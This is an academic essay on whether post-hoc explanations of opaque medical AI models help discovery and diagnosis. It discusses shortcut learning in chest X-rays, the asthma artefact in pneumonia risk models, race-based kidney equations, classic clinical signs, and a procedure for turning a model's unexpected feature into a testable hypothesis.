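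Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks. Philosophers had argued that scientists can't justify a claim that rests on an opaque model's output, because they can't examine the reasons behind it. Duede agrees that this holds when scientists treat the output itself as the finding. But if they only use the output to arrive at a hypothesis, and then justify the hypothesis by other means, the model's opacity doesn't affect the justification.

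One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric measurements or by algebraic quantities, and they suspected that the two kinds of description were connected but didn't know how. A team trained a network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from the geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%, so there was probably a connection to find. The team then calculated which measurements the network's accuracy depended on most, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope of a knot, and guessed a formula that related it to the signature. They looked for knots that broke the formula, found some, and revised it until they could prove that for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots)

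|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here c is a fixed number, and vol and inj are two other geometric measurements. The theorem means that the signature is half the slope, give or take an amount that depends on those measurements. Its proof doesn't involve a neural network, so the theorem would still be true even if the network's accuracy turned out to be the result of a bug.

In the other case, geophysicists had a theory of where earthquake aftershocks occur, but its predictions scored only 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means always ranking a place that had an aftershock above a place that didn't. A network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was an input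 or an output of the network. According to Duede, nobody needs to know whether the network represented them internally, because the improved theory is what needs justification.

The paper's general recipe ends with the instruction to justify the hypothesis "by means distinct from those used to produce it". This is harder in medicine than in mathematics because a medical study, unlike a proof, can inherit a fault from the model that suggested the hypothesis. If researchers tested the eye-colour hypothesis on the photographs the model had learned from, they would very likely find the correlation again, even if it existed nowhere else. They need to test it on other patients, preferably from other clinics.

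An explanation may also be harder to do without in medicine than in the knot case. Duede considers the objection that the team did interpret the network when it calculated which measurements mattered. He replies that the measurements were already on a list that anyone could read, so the team could have found the important ones by trying every combination, only more slowly. This seems right for knots. But a photograph of an eye is a grid of pixels, with no list of candidate features to try. Someone has to pick out "colour of the iris" from the image before anyone can test it, and she may notice it only because of an explanation.

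Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) give explanation a larger role in science. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, they call explainability a prerequisite for ensuring the scientific value of an outcome. They are mostly talking about outcomes that scientists want to use as results, and Duede would agree about those. They and Duede disagree only if explainability is also meant to be a prerequisite for hypotheses, and in that case the aftershock study looks like a counterexample.

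A diagnosis is a result that someone acts on. Duede names medical diagnosis as a setting where opacity does raise reasonable doubt about whether a decision is justified. He therefore draws the boundary where Robbins does, between the model's output about a patient, which needs justification, and the eye colour, which is so far only an idea.

### Whether a hypothesis generator has to be faithful

Robbins's 2025 paper is more pessimistic about post-hoc explanations than his first one. The point of machine learning, he argues, is to detect patterns that people can't put into words, so any explanation in words is a translation from a language nobody can read. If someone tells you that a German sentence means "have a nice day" and you know no German, you can't judge the translation. (Researchers can do somewhat better than this. The experiments that removed patches from breast scans did measure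 how faithful a heat map was, without anyone having to read the network's internal numbers.)

Even so, he thinks explanations can be useful to researchers. If a model is good at recognising skin cancer, an explanation might point to a feature that nobody had connected with the disease, and the feature might turn out to help with diagnosis. The explanation doesn't have to match the model perfectly for this purpose. He calls such a system a "hypothesis generator".

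Suppose the explanation lists eye colour. We still wouldn't know whether the model used it or whether it is a sign of the disease.

If the model used eye colour and eye colour is a sign, then, as Robbins described, the study confirms the sign and the researchers also learn that the model had been using a good reason.

The model may instead have used eye colour even though it is not a sign of the disease. Perhaps most of the sick patients in the training data came from one clinic, where the camera gave everyone's eyes a greenish cast. Eye colour is then a shortcut, and a study in other clinics will find no link between it and the disease. The researchers will have to drop the hypothesis, but they will have good reason to suspect that the model does badly wherever the cameras are different.

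Now suppose the explanation is unfaithful. The model relied on a slight yellowing of the white of the eye, a familiar sign of liver trouble, but a researcher who saw the heat map highlight the eye took it to mean the iris. If the colour of the iris is also a sign of liver trouble, the study will confirm it. The discovery is as good as it would have been with a faithful explanation, because the evidence for it comes from the patients in the study. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model uses the iris.

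If the explanation is unfaithful and eye colour is not a diagnostic sign, the study finds nothing and the money spent on it is wasted. The team may also withdraw the model because they believe it relied on a shortcut, when it actually used a good reason.

Robbins is right that a sound study of eye colour will have the same result however faithful the explanation was. But the explanation's faithfulness affects what that result implies about the model. If the study finds no association, researchers can't tell whether the model was using a shortcut or the explanation was wrong unless they have measured faithfulness separately.

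How faithfully a method explains the model also affects the cost of a discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that each study of a suggestion costs £200,000. If one in ten suggestions from a faithful method holds up, a new diagnostic sign costs £2 million on average. If only one in a hundred from an unfaithful method does, the cost rises to £20 million, and the hospital would do better to ask its senior doctors what they have noticed over the years. The explanation doesn't have to match the model perfectly, but if it doesn't match at all, the model has contributed nothing and the suggestions are guesses.

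(Unfaithful explanations probably do better than guesses in practice. A method that gets the feature wrong will often pick one that occurs together with the right one, and a feature like that has a better than average chance of predicting the disease.)

A more serious problem is that an unfaithful explanation can hide a discovery. Suppose the model had found something new in the iris, but the explanation attributed the output to the yellowing. Doctors and researchers would see a familiar reason and no new hypothesis to test, so nobody would run the study that Robbins's argument relies on to correct the explanation's mistakes.

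The patterns that he says people can't put into words lead to a similar loss. For example, a model might pick up some texture in the iris for which the nearest English phrase is "eye colour". Researchers would then test colour, find no connection with the disease, and drop the matter, although the texture was a real sign. Before giving up, they would do well to go back to the images and check whether the model's output changes when someone alters only the colour.

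### The patient in the room

Studies take months or years, and doctors have to treat patients in the meantime. Suppose the model has just diagnosed the disease in a fifty-year-old woman, and the explanation consists almost entirely of her eye colour. Her doctor has to decide this week whether to start treatment, but nobody has tested whether eye colour is linked to the disease.

A doctor uses the model's accuracy twice if she reasons that eye colour is probably a good sign because an accurate model used it, and then counts this woman's eye colour as further evidence of the disease. Suppose that in validation the model diagnosed the disease in 1,000 patients and was right about 900 of them. If the woman resembles those patients, the doctor can put her chance of having the disease at about 90% before reading any explanation. The doctor then learns from the explanation that the output depended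 mostly on eye colour, as it did for 50 of the 1,000 patients. The model could have been right about all 50 or wrong about all 50 and still have been right about 900 overall. The explanation therefore gives the doctor no reason to raise her estimate above 90%, and no particular reason to lower it. Further validation would help her, specifically the model's record on those 50 patients.

An unfamiliar reason may still make her more careful, and that seems sensible. She might order another test sooner. But she would be responding to her own ignorance about eye colour, and the explanation would not have given her any evidence for the diagnosis.

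She may also be tempted to fill the gap with a theory. Genes that affect pigment also do other things in the body, so she could easily imagine one of them causing both the eye colour and the disease. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend towards one. On scientific discovery, they weighed the potential for new knowledge against the risk of false mechanistic reasoning. The eye-colour story would carry this risk, because its mechanism sounds right but nobody has tested it.

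Doctors have also made this mistake without AI. Pierce and colleagues give the example of dopamine, which makes the kidneys produce more urine. Doctors used to give it to patients to prevent acute kidney injury. The physiology made good sense, and doctors knew much more about dopamine than anyone knows about the woman's eye colour. But randomised trials showed that patients who got dopamine had more kidney injury and were more likely to die, and doctors stopped using it for this purpose.

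A model's validation record gives a doctor better justification for relying on its output than an explanation does. Pierce and colleagues describe a clinician in a busy intensive care unit who receives an interpretation of a patient's data, whether from an AI system or another source. She will mostly want to know how accurate such interpretations are. If they are more accurate than any other tool she has, she is justified in using them, even if the theory behind the system later turns out to be wrong. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that a doctor can appraise the development and testing of an opaque model as she would a treatment trial. She can compare her patient with the people in the training data if those people are well described, and she doesn't need an explanation of the output to do so.

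She should look at the conditions of the tests as well as the people. The review quotes a critic who thinks that trials of AI transfer less well to new settings than trials of drugs do. The critic points out that one model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that careful reporting of how developers built and tested a model would reveal such weaknesses, and that an explanation of the output might not. The Thai example seems to support them, since staff can see for themselves when a photograph was taken in bad light.

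As Pierce and colleagues acknowledge, a validation record describes a group. However good the reporting, the woman of fifty may be among the 100 whom the model misdiagnosed. Her doctor might find that out from an explanation made of familiar considerations, but not from one that lists only her eye colour. Funer (2022) adds that reliable outcomes are enough for some clinical decisions, while others require insight into the output because they involve value judgements. Citing her eye colour, whose relevance is untested, doesn't provide this insight. For example, it won't help the woman and her doctor decide how much discomfort from a harsher treatment is worth accepting for a better chance of recovery.

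### Outputs that someone can check

The doctor may be able to find out whether the model is right about this patient, which is better than relying on an average. This possibility is central to Robbins's 2025 paper. He calls an output verifiable if someone can establish independently whether it is correct. In his example, he can check his daughter's claim that she has cleaned her room by going to look. When she tells him that school was great, there is nothing to look at, so he asks her what was great about it.

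When a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor takes a biopsy, and the laboratory result confirms or contradicts the classification. Robbins argues that the biopsy gives the doctor all the control that people had hoped to get from an explanation. Once the result is back, it makes no difference to the patient whether the model relied on an unusual pattern at the mole's edge or on the colour of her eyes. It still matters to a researcher, because the edge pattern might be a new sign of cancer, which he can test on every mole that has a laboratory result.

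Games provide another kind of verification, because later play can show whether an unfamiliar move was good. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program played a move so odd that the estimated chance of anyone playing it was one in 10,000. Commentators thought it was strange or bad, but as the game went on they saw that it was brilliant. A single case can't confirm an unfamiliar diagnostic feature in the same way. The result of a Go game depends only on the moves, whereas a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it, so one good result shows very little about the reason behind the decision.

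Robbins's argument works best for positive results on moles, where the check is cheap, safe and quick. When the model classifies a mole as harmless, the patient usually goes home without a biopsy, and if the model is wrong, nobody finds out until the cancer has grown. A biopsy of a suspected tumour deep in the brain is itself dangerous. An anaesthetist can verify a warning of low oxygen in the next few hours by waiting, but the warning is meant to let her act sooner. The outputs in these last three cases are all verifiable in Robbins's sense, but the doctor may have to decide whether to act before she has verified them, and she then has to rely on the model's validation record.

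Some outputs can't be verified at all. Robbins calls outputs about what is best, such as the best candidate for a job, "ideals". Even if the person hired does well, someone else might have done better. The opaque model's ranking of the removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with cancer is also an ideal, because she can't both have the operation and go without it to compare the results. Trials can show how groups of women did with each treatment, but the ranking also depends partly on how she weighs survival against everything else that matters to her.

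Explanations are also less useful for discovery in hiring. An explanation of a hiring model might show a feature that the committee had overlooked, but Robbins thinks this would only add one more opinion to the discussion. The committee would ask why the feature matters, and the model couldn't explain that. Researchers can test a hypothesis about eye colour because evidence independent of the model, such as a biopsy, establishes who has the disease. Hiring has no comparable test for who the best candidate was. A hypothesis generator is useful only if there is a way to find out which hypotheses are right, and diagnosis usually provides one.

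### Whether discovery has ethical value

Robbins concludes that explanations have epistemic value but no ethical value. Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, thinks they have both. He opposes the attitude he sums up as "whatever heals is right", and argues that explicable systems support the ethical principles of medicine both in direct contact between patient and doctor and, in the longer term, by helping science progress in a way informed by medical practice. If an explanation leads to a new diagnostic sign that saves lives, it would be odd to say that the explanation had no ethical value.

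Part of this disagreement is about the word "ethical". Robbins uses it for the aim of a principle of explicability, which is to prevent the harm that opacity could cause, and he never denies that medical knowledge is good for people. But Herzog's point fits even this narrow definition fairly well, because opacity harms patients if thousands of them go undiagnosed when nobody investigates what an accurate model had detected.

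A more important difference is which patients benefit. Pierce and colleagues distinguish between the current patient and the future patient. They hold that the medical community has a duty to give the best care it can now, which justifies using a system that is more accurate than physicians, and also a duty to improve that care by learning why things happen. Their example is a hypothetical drug that completely prevents acute kidney injury in patients with sepsis. Because sepsis can kill in other ways, the drug might save many lives or very few, and we couldn't determine which from accurate predictions of kidney injury. Someone has to work out the causes, and that work will mostly benefit people who fall ill later.

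Pierce and colleagues want an explanation of the disease for those patients, but a post-hoc explanation describes the model and at best gives researchers a lead to follow up. So the ethical value that Herzog has in mind is real, but it depends on the lead being good and on somebody doing the research. The woman of fifty gets none of that value. Her doctor can't defend a wrong diagnosis by pointing out that the reason behind it was an interesting hypothesis. If the doctor treated her because of the eye colour, to see what happened, the doctor would be running an experiment and would need the woman's consent and an ethics committee's approval.

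*Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression (2022)* warns that the short-term benefits of inexplicable AI are tempting but should not outweigh the long-term advantages of a more individual and patient-centred medicine. If this meant withholding an accurate opaque model from people who are ill now, they would be worse off for the benefit of others, and they could reasonably object. This choice seldom arises, because a hospital can use an opaque model on today's patients while researchers apply explanation methods to the same model and records.

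If the ethical value of explanations lies in discovery, researchers can get most of it from stored data, and no doctor needs to see an explanation before making a decision. Herzog's argument therefore supports a duty on developers and hospitals to let researchers study their models much more strongly than it supports a rule that every output must come with an explanation.

Herzog's phrase about progress informed by practice suggests a reason to involve doctors. A dermatologist who saw the same odd edge pattern in the explanations for twenty moles might realise what it was, while a researcher with only the images would not. Explanations seem to sway people who haven't yet formed their own view, so a hospital could show her the explanation only after she has recorded her diagnosis. It could also give her an easy way to report anything she didn't recognise.

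## What makes a newly found feature an acceptable reason

Someone who finds an unfamiliar feature in an explanation needs to know what would make it a good reason for a diagnosis. Robbins gives race as an example of an unethical consideration and star signs as an example of an irrelevant one. Both are easy to rule out because most people have decided against them before they read any explanation. But nobody can say in advance whether an odd pattern at the edge of a mole is relevant.

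A feature can help predict a diagnosis and still be a bad reason for it, as a child's star sign would be for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In many US states, children must be five by 1 September to start school, so the youngest in a class have August birthdays. Timothy Layton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that doctors in those states diagnosed ADHD about a third more often in children born in August than in those born in September. A model trained on records of these diagnoses could therefore use star signs to predict ADHD better than chance. But the likely reason for the difference is that adults compare the August children with classmates who are almost a year older, and mistake ordinary immaturity for a disorder.

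### Four conditions

A new feature is an acceptable reason for a diagnosis if it meets four conditions:

1. It is associated with the disease, strongly enough to matter medically.
2. The association is not an artefact of how the data arose, for example of who got tested, who got treated or which camera took the picture.
3. The association holds in other hospitals, where the patients, staff and equipment differ.
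4. It is ethically permissible to use the feature for the decision.

A feature can fail any one of these conditions and meet the rest. For example, the risk of cancer rises by roughly a tenth for every extra 10 cm of height. This is true in many countries, it is probably not an artefact, and nobody minds a doctor noticing a patient's height. But the association is so weak that no doctor should suspect cancer because a patient is tall.

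A chest drain on an X-ray is a strong sign of a collapsed lung in every hospital, because doctors insert the tube to let the air out after they have found the collapse. The patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes experiments on two large public collections of chest X-rays, in which performance dropped when the researchers excluded images with drains. It also gives the example of pen marks in skin photographs, since doctors tend to draw around lesions that already worry them.

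A diagnostic feature that is not an artefact can still fail to hold in other places or at later times. Loss of smell, for example, was a good reason to suspect COVID-19 in 2020, when the association was strong and had a biological cause. The association became much weaker when the omicron variants spread, because far fewer people who caught them lost their sense of smell.

Finally, suppose a model detects early Parkinson's disease from a change in how people type, and the change is a reliable sign everywhere. A hospital would be wrong to read its patients' private messages to look for it, but using the same feature would be acceptable if the patients agreed to a typing test.

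### Asthma in the pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for a standard statistical formula (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

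Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), explain that this was a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their death rate below the average for pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The project team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home. The team chose the statistical formula, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

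Asthmatic patients with pneumonia would probably have a low death rate in any hospital that sends them to intensive care, so testing the model in more hospitals might well have made it look better. But the low death rate depended on the treatment, and the model was supposed to help decide who got that treatment. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die at home, that intensive care reduces this to 8%, and that 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records will rate the asthmatic patients as lower risk than the others. If the hospital therefore sends them home, 20% of them will die, because the model's estimate was accurate only for asthmatic patients who received intensive care.

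In later slides, Caruana (2022) calls this a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they get now, and under that care patients with asthma do have a lower risk. So whether a feature such as asthma meets the four conditions depends on the decision it is used for.

Caruana and his co-authors trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 of these patients and found the asthma pattern again. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to protect people. The researchers suspect the same cause, and would edit both out of the model if further investigation confirmed it. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for a kidney function blood test, presumably because staff rarely order that test for people who look well.

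The team caught the asthma rule because doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs. They would have had no warning about an unfamiliar feature. If the records had included an obscure blood protein that is high in people with asthma, the model would have linked high levels of it to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia. Researchers could easily have mistaken this for a discovery and started looking for a drug that raises the protein.

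### Shortcuts that work in more than one hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many groups took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another. A network could then get the right answer by detecting any difference between the two sources, however trivial. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes how he, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks in the same way to see what the networks relied on.

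The networks scored 0.992 on new X-rays from the sources they had trained on, but 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals. The team then repeated the experiment with two collections from a single region, expecting fewer such differences, but the score fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the patient's shoulders, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of the letters differed between the sources. To test whether the letters affected the network's output, the team swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%.

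Testing in other hospitals exposes a shortcut like the letters, because other hospitals use different letters. But some shortcuts also work elsewhere. In both sets of X-rays, a larger share of the patients with COVID-19 than of the other patients were men, and the two groups differed in similar ways in how they sat or lay. The networks could also learn to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and did so accurately in new hospitals. DeGrave thinks the networks probably used both sex and position, and that only a minority of their performance came from signs of the disease in the lungs. An association that holds in other hospitals can therefore still be an artefact if those hospitals collected their data in a similar way.

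Sex is a harder case than the letters, because men did tend to get more severe COVID-19. But the doctor already knows the patient's sex, so if the network also used it, she may count it twice and learn less about the lungs than she thinks.

The team tried to remove the letters by cropping each X-ray to its centre and training the networks again. The retrained networks did no better in other hospitals, probably because many other shortcuts remained. Training on X-rays with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and the same period helped more. It raised the score on outside X-rays from 0.70 to 0.80, although the networks had about a twentieth as many images to learn from. To find out whether an unfamiliar feature is real, researchers have to make the same kind of comparison, between sick and healthy people from the same clinics.

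### Race in X-rays and in kidney equations

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's recorded race from medical images. As far as DeGrave knows, no doctor can do this, and researchers looked for an explanation in other differences between the patients but found no clear one. In the team's 2022 version, with Judy Gichoya as first author, the networks still succeeded on X-rays filtered so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

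This doesn't show that networks trained to find a disease use race. But they could, and it might raise their measured accuracy. As with the uninsured patients in the sepsis example, giving Black patients lower scores would match the records better if doctors had tested these patients less often in the past. In Robbins's view, someone who hard-codes a decision would leave race out. A developer can't do that with an X-ray, because deleting the entry for race from the patient's file doesn't change the image.

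Explanations may not help either. DeGrave points out that heat maps are bad at revealing features like sex, which affect every part of the image only slightly. Race may well be similar. It is also hard to see how anyone could accept a feature that nobody can describe, since a doctor can't look for it herself and a researcher can't tell whether it reflects the patient's body, the X-ray machine or the way the hospital processes its images.

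Robbins distinguishes between a model that uses skin colour and one that works badly for some skin colours. A program that classifies moles did worse on dark skin, but he denies that it used skin colour as a consideration. A newly found sign could also work less well for some skin colours. If a faint redness around a mole indicated cancer, it would be a good reason for concern wherever a doctor could see it, but its absence would mean little on skin where redness rarely shows.

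Medicine has already built race into equations and then removed it. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. From 1999, widely used American equations also multiplied the result for Black patients, by about 1.21 in the first version and 1.159 in a 2009 version. Their developers had found that Black participants' kidneys filtered faster, on average, than those of other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The usual explanation was that Black people had more muscle, though the evidence for this was weak.

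The multiplier could harm Black patients by delaying kidney transplants. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their result is 20 or lower. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the 2009 equation gives 18 for both before adjusting for race. The white patient can start building up waiting time, but the multiplier raises the Black patient's result to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is too high to qualify.

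In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. Race is a social category and a poor predictor of a person's muscle mass, and the equations offered no sensible way to classify a patient with one Black parent. Researchers in several African countries had also found that the equations were more accurate there without the multiplier, so the association did not hold everywhere. Since 2023, American transplant programmes have had to restore the waiting time that Black patients lost because of the multiplier.

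But the association did not disappear from the American data. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, reported in 2021 that it typically underestimates Black patients' results by 3.6 points and overestimates everyone else's by 3.9. The old equation had overestimated Black patients' results by 3.7. The case for the change therefore depended a good deal on ethics, and on which errors do more harm. Inker and colleagues also found that the gap between the groups narrowed when they added a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, which depends less on muscle. Race had partly been a proxy for something a laboratory could measure. If a model finds a feature that predicts well but is unethical to use, it seems worth looking for what explains its predictive value.

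### Three signs on the body

Doctors have been finding odd signs of disease for much longer than models have, and some signs have lasted better than others.

The Kayser-Fleischer ring, a copper-coloured ring at the edge of the cornea in Wilson's disease, is about as good as an odd sign can be. According to Sabhapandit, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Presence of pseudo-Kayser-Fleischer rings in patients without Wilson disease*, it occurs in 95% of patients whose nervous system is affected and in half of those with liver disease. *Wilson’s Disease in Childhood and the Challenges in Its Diagnosis* explains that the ring now counts for two points in the Leipzig score, a formal points system in which a total of four makes the disease highly likely. A ring alone therefore calls for more tests, while a ring with typical neurological symptoms is enough. *Biochemical diagnosis of Wilson’s disease*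 reports that two European medical societies recommend the score, while the American liver association has its own procedure.

Even this sign can be confused with something else. Sabhapandit and her colleagues examined 750 patients at a hospital in Hyderabad, most of whom had jaundice, and found deposits in the corneas of 98. Of these, 31 had true rings, and all 31 had Wilson's disease. The other 67 had a yellowish tint from bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. Six months later, the tint had gone in every patient the team could still examine, but none of the true rings had disappeared.

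The perfect match between true rings and the disease is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ring was one of the criteria for the diagnosis, and the team confirmed that a deposit was a false ring partly by finding no other evidence of Wilson's disease. Still, the study shows how much it matters to describe a sign exactly. In these patients, a deposit in the cornea indicated Wilson's disease less than a third of the time. A granular brown deposit in the innermost layers of the cornea is a much better sign, but a heat map that highlighted the edge of the eye wouldn't show which of the two the model had used.

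The diagonal earlobe crease, a wrinkle running across the earlobe, has proved less useful. Sanders Frank described it in patients with coronary artery disease in 1973. Więckowski, Gallina and colleagues (2021), in *Diagonal Earlobe Crease (Frank’s Sign) for Diagnosis of Coronary Artery Disease*, reviewed 13 studies with 3,951 patients. In most of the studies, the crease was less than twice as common in people with narrowed arteries as in people without. They conclude that its presence or absence shouldn't change how doctors manage a patient, although it could be part of an examination because it is so easy to check. *Cutaneous signs of selected cardiovascular disorders*, a more recent review, repeats this conclusion.

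Age may explain part of the association, since both earlobe creases and heart disease become more common as people get older. In one of the 13 studies, the men with a crease were 60 on average and those without were 52. The studies also defined the crease in nine different ways, and nearly all the patients had already been referred for a scan of their arteries, so the results may not apply to other people with creased earlobes. However, Więckowski and colleagues note that the crease is about as accurate as an exercise electrocardiogram at detecting narrowed arteries. Doctors have used that test for decades, though it also shows them other things, such as how much exercise the patient can tolerate.

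The closest real case to Robbins's example of eye colour is uveal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye. Ezekiel Weis and colleagues combined the existing studies in 2006 and found that the odds of this cancer were about 1.75 times as high for people with light irises. Doctors accept light irises as a risk factor, but only about five people in a million get the cancer each year in the United States. If half of the population had light eyes, the annual risk would be roughly six in a million for them and four in a million for everyone else. A doctor who finds a suspicious spot at the back of someone's eye will learn far more from the spot than from iris colour.

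Eye colour is associated with a disease, but it still isn't much of a reason to diagnose that disease. If Robbins's imaginary model based a diagnosis mostly on eye colour, the association would have to be far stronger than this one.

### Predicting a disease and causing it

None of these signs has to cause the disease to be a good reason for a diagnosis. In Wilson's disease, excess copper causes both the ring and the liver damage, so the ring is a sign of the copper. Drugs that remove the copper help the patient, but removing the ring would not. The lack of pigment in light irises might itself make the cancer more likely, or the genes that cause the light colour might do so in some other way. A doctor can use eye colour as a risk factor without knowing which.

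Explanations of models make it easy to confuse what predicts a condition with what causes it. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but the explanation highlighted the patient's eyeball. The eyeball caused the model's output but not the tumour. For this reason, developers often remove the eyes and skull from brain scans before training. The mistake is harder to spot when the feature makes medical sense, like low blood pressure in CHAI's example of a sepsis alert.

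For many diagnoses, a feature is an acceptable reason if it predicts the condition. But if a decision will change whatever sustains the association, as sending asthmatic patients home would have done, someone needs to know what sustains it.

### Whether anyone has to know the mechanism

Philosophers disagree about how much doctors need to know about causes. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. An association alone could be due to chance or a third factor, and a mechanism alone might be too weak to matter or be cancelled out by another.

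Ignaz Semmelweis is a standard example in this debate. In 1847 he made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and far fewer mothers died of fever. Many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because nobody yet knew about germs and he couldn't give a convincing mechanism. Russo and Williamson think their reaction fits how doctors judge causal claims. The case also seems to be a good argument against waiting for a mechanism, since women went on dying in hospitals that didn't adopt the practice.

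In their review, Blackman and Veerapen quote Alex London's claim that the findings of rigorous testing are often "more reliable and reflective of causal relationships" than the theories meant to explain them. The review also includes a critic's objection to comparing opaque models with poorly understood drugs. The critic argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she took into account.

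Researchers also can't assign a feature such as asthma or green eyes at random, as they can a drug, so the people who have the feature may differ in other ways from the people who don't. This makes it harder to rule out artefacts, so a known mechanism is more useful for a feature than for a drug that has passed a large trial. But a diagnostic feature only has to predict the disease, and researchers can test whether it does by examining enough ordinary patients and checking who has it. Russo and Williamson's argument is about causes, so it is compatible with using a sign that nobody can explain.

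Mechanisms are most helpful for working out where a sign will fail. Because the body gets rid of copper through the bile, a doctor can expect copper to build up in other diseases that block bile flow. Sabhapandit and colleagues report that this happens in one of them, primary biliary cholangitis. The doctor will then be more careful about a ring in a patient who might have that disease. She couldn't have worked this out from the correlation between rings and Wilson's disease.

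Plausible mechanisms are also easy to propose. To explain the earlobe crease, researchers have suggested ageing skin, degenerating collagen, poor blood supply and the shortening of chromosomes' ends. An autopsy study in 2020 found damage to a small artery in creased earlobes. *Warning Function of Frank's Sign in Pre-Existing Cardiac Disease Patients* still describes the mechanism as unclear, and none of these ideas has made the crease a better predictor of heart disease.

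If the odd pattern at the edge of a mole keeps predicting cancer in patients from several clinics, doctors would therefore be wrong to reject it just because nobody can explain it. But doctors who relied on it wouldn't know what might make it stop working, so they would have to keep checking it, especially after a clinic bought new cameras or began to see different patients.

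## How to test an unexpected diagnostic feature

An explanation that keeps pointing to patients' eyes is not yet a hypothesis, because nobody could show it to be wrong. To turn it into a diagnostic sign, researchers have to:

1. name the feature;
2. define how to measure it without the model;
3. write down the hypothesis before they see the data that will test it;
4. test it on new patients;
5. check whether something else, such as the choice of clinics, accounts for the result;
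6. find out what the feature adds to what doctors already measure.

(Whether it is ethical to use the feature is a separate question, which no amount of counting will settle.)

### Naming the feature

One heat map that highlights the iris may be a fluke, so researchers need to look at many. Roscher and colleagues describe a program that grouped similar heat maps so that a person could get an overall impression without looking at every one. If one large group highlights the iris, someone still has to work out what about the iris matters.

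Economists have developed a careful procedure for testing unexpected features. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a neural network on police photographs from a North Carolina county to predict judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. The network scored 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so something in the photographs was related to the judges' decisions.

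Heat maps did little to help identify the unexpected feature. When the economists tried one on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because age affects almost all of it. Even a more selective map doesn't show the direction of the effect. For example, a map for a cat detector might highlight the whiskers without showing whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a cat.

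Comparing real photographs of people the judge jailed and people he released doesn't work well either, because any two faces differ in too many ways. If faces varied only in 200 yes-or-no features, each present in half the population, two random faces would differ in about 100 of them, and perhaps one of those would affect his decision.

Ludwig and Mullainathan started with an artificial face and changed it in small steps, each time raising the network's predicted chance of jail. Unrestricted changes soon produce something that no longer looks like a face, so they used a second network, which generates realistic police photographs, and allowed only changes that kept the result looking like one. In one pair of images, the predicted chance of jail was 13% for one version of a man and 41% for the other.

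The researchers showed 50 such pairs of images to each of 54 people recruited online, who guessed which version was more likely to go to jail and found out after each guess whether they were right. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. When the researchers asked what differed between the images, nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the man was.

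The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people name the feature, because they might have seen in the image pairs whatever they already had in mind. These strangers agreed on grooming, which suggests that the difference was really in the images. Another 343 people then rated grooming in more than 32,000 real photographs, and their ratings correlated with both the network's predictions and the judges' decisions. When Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, people named a second feature, a heavy or full face.

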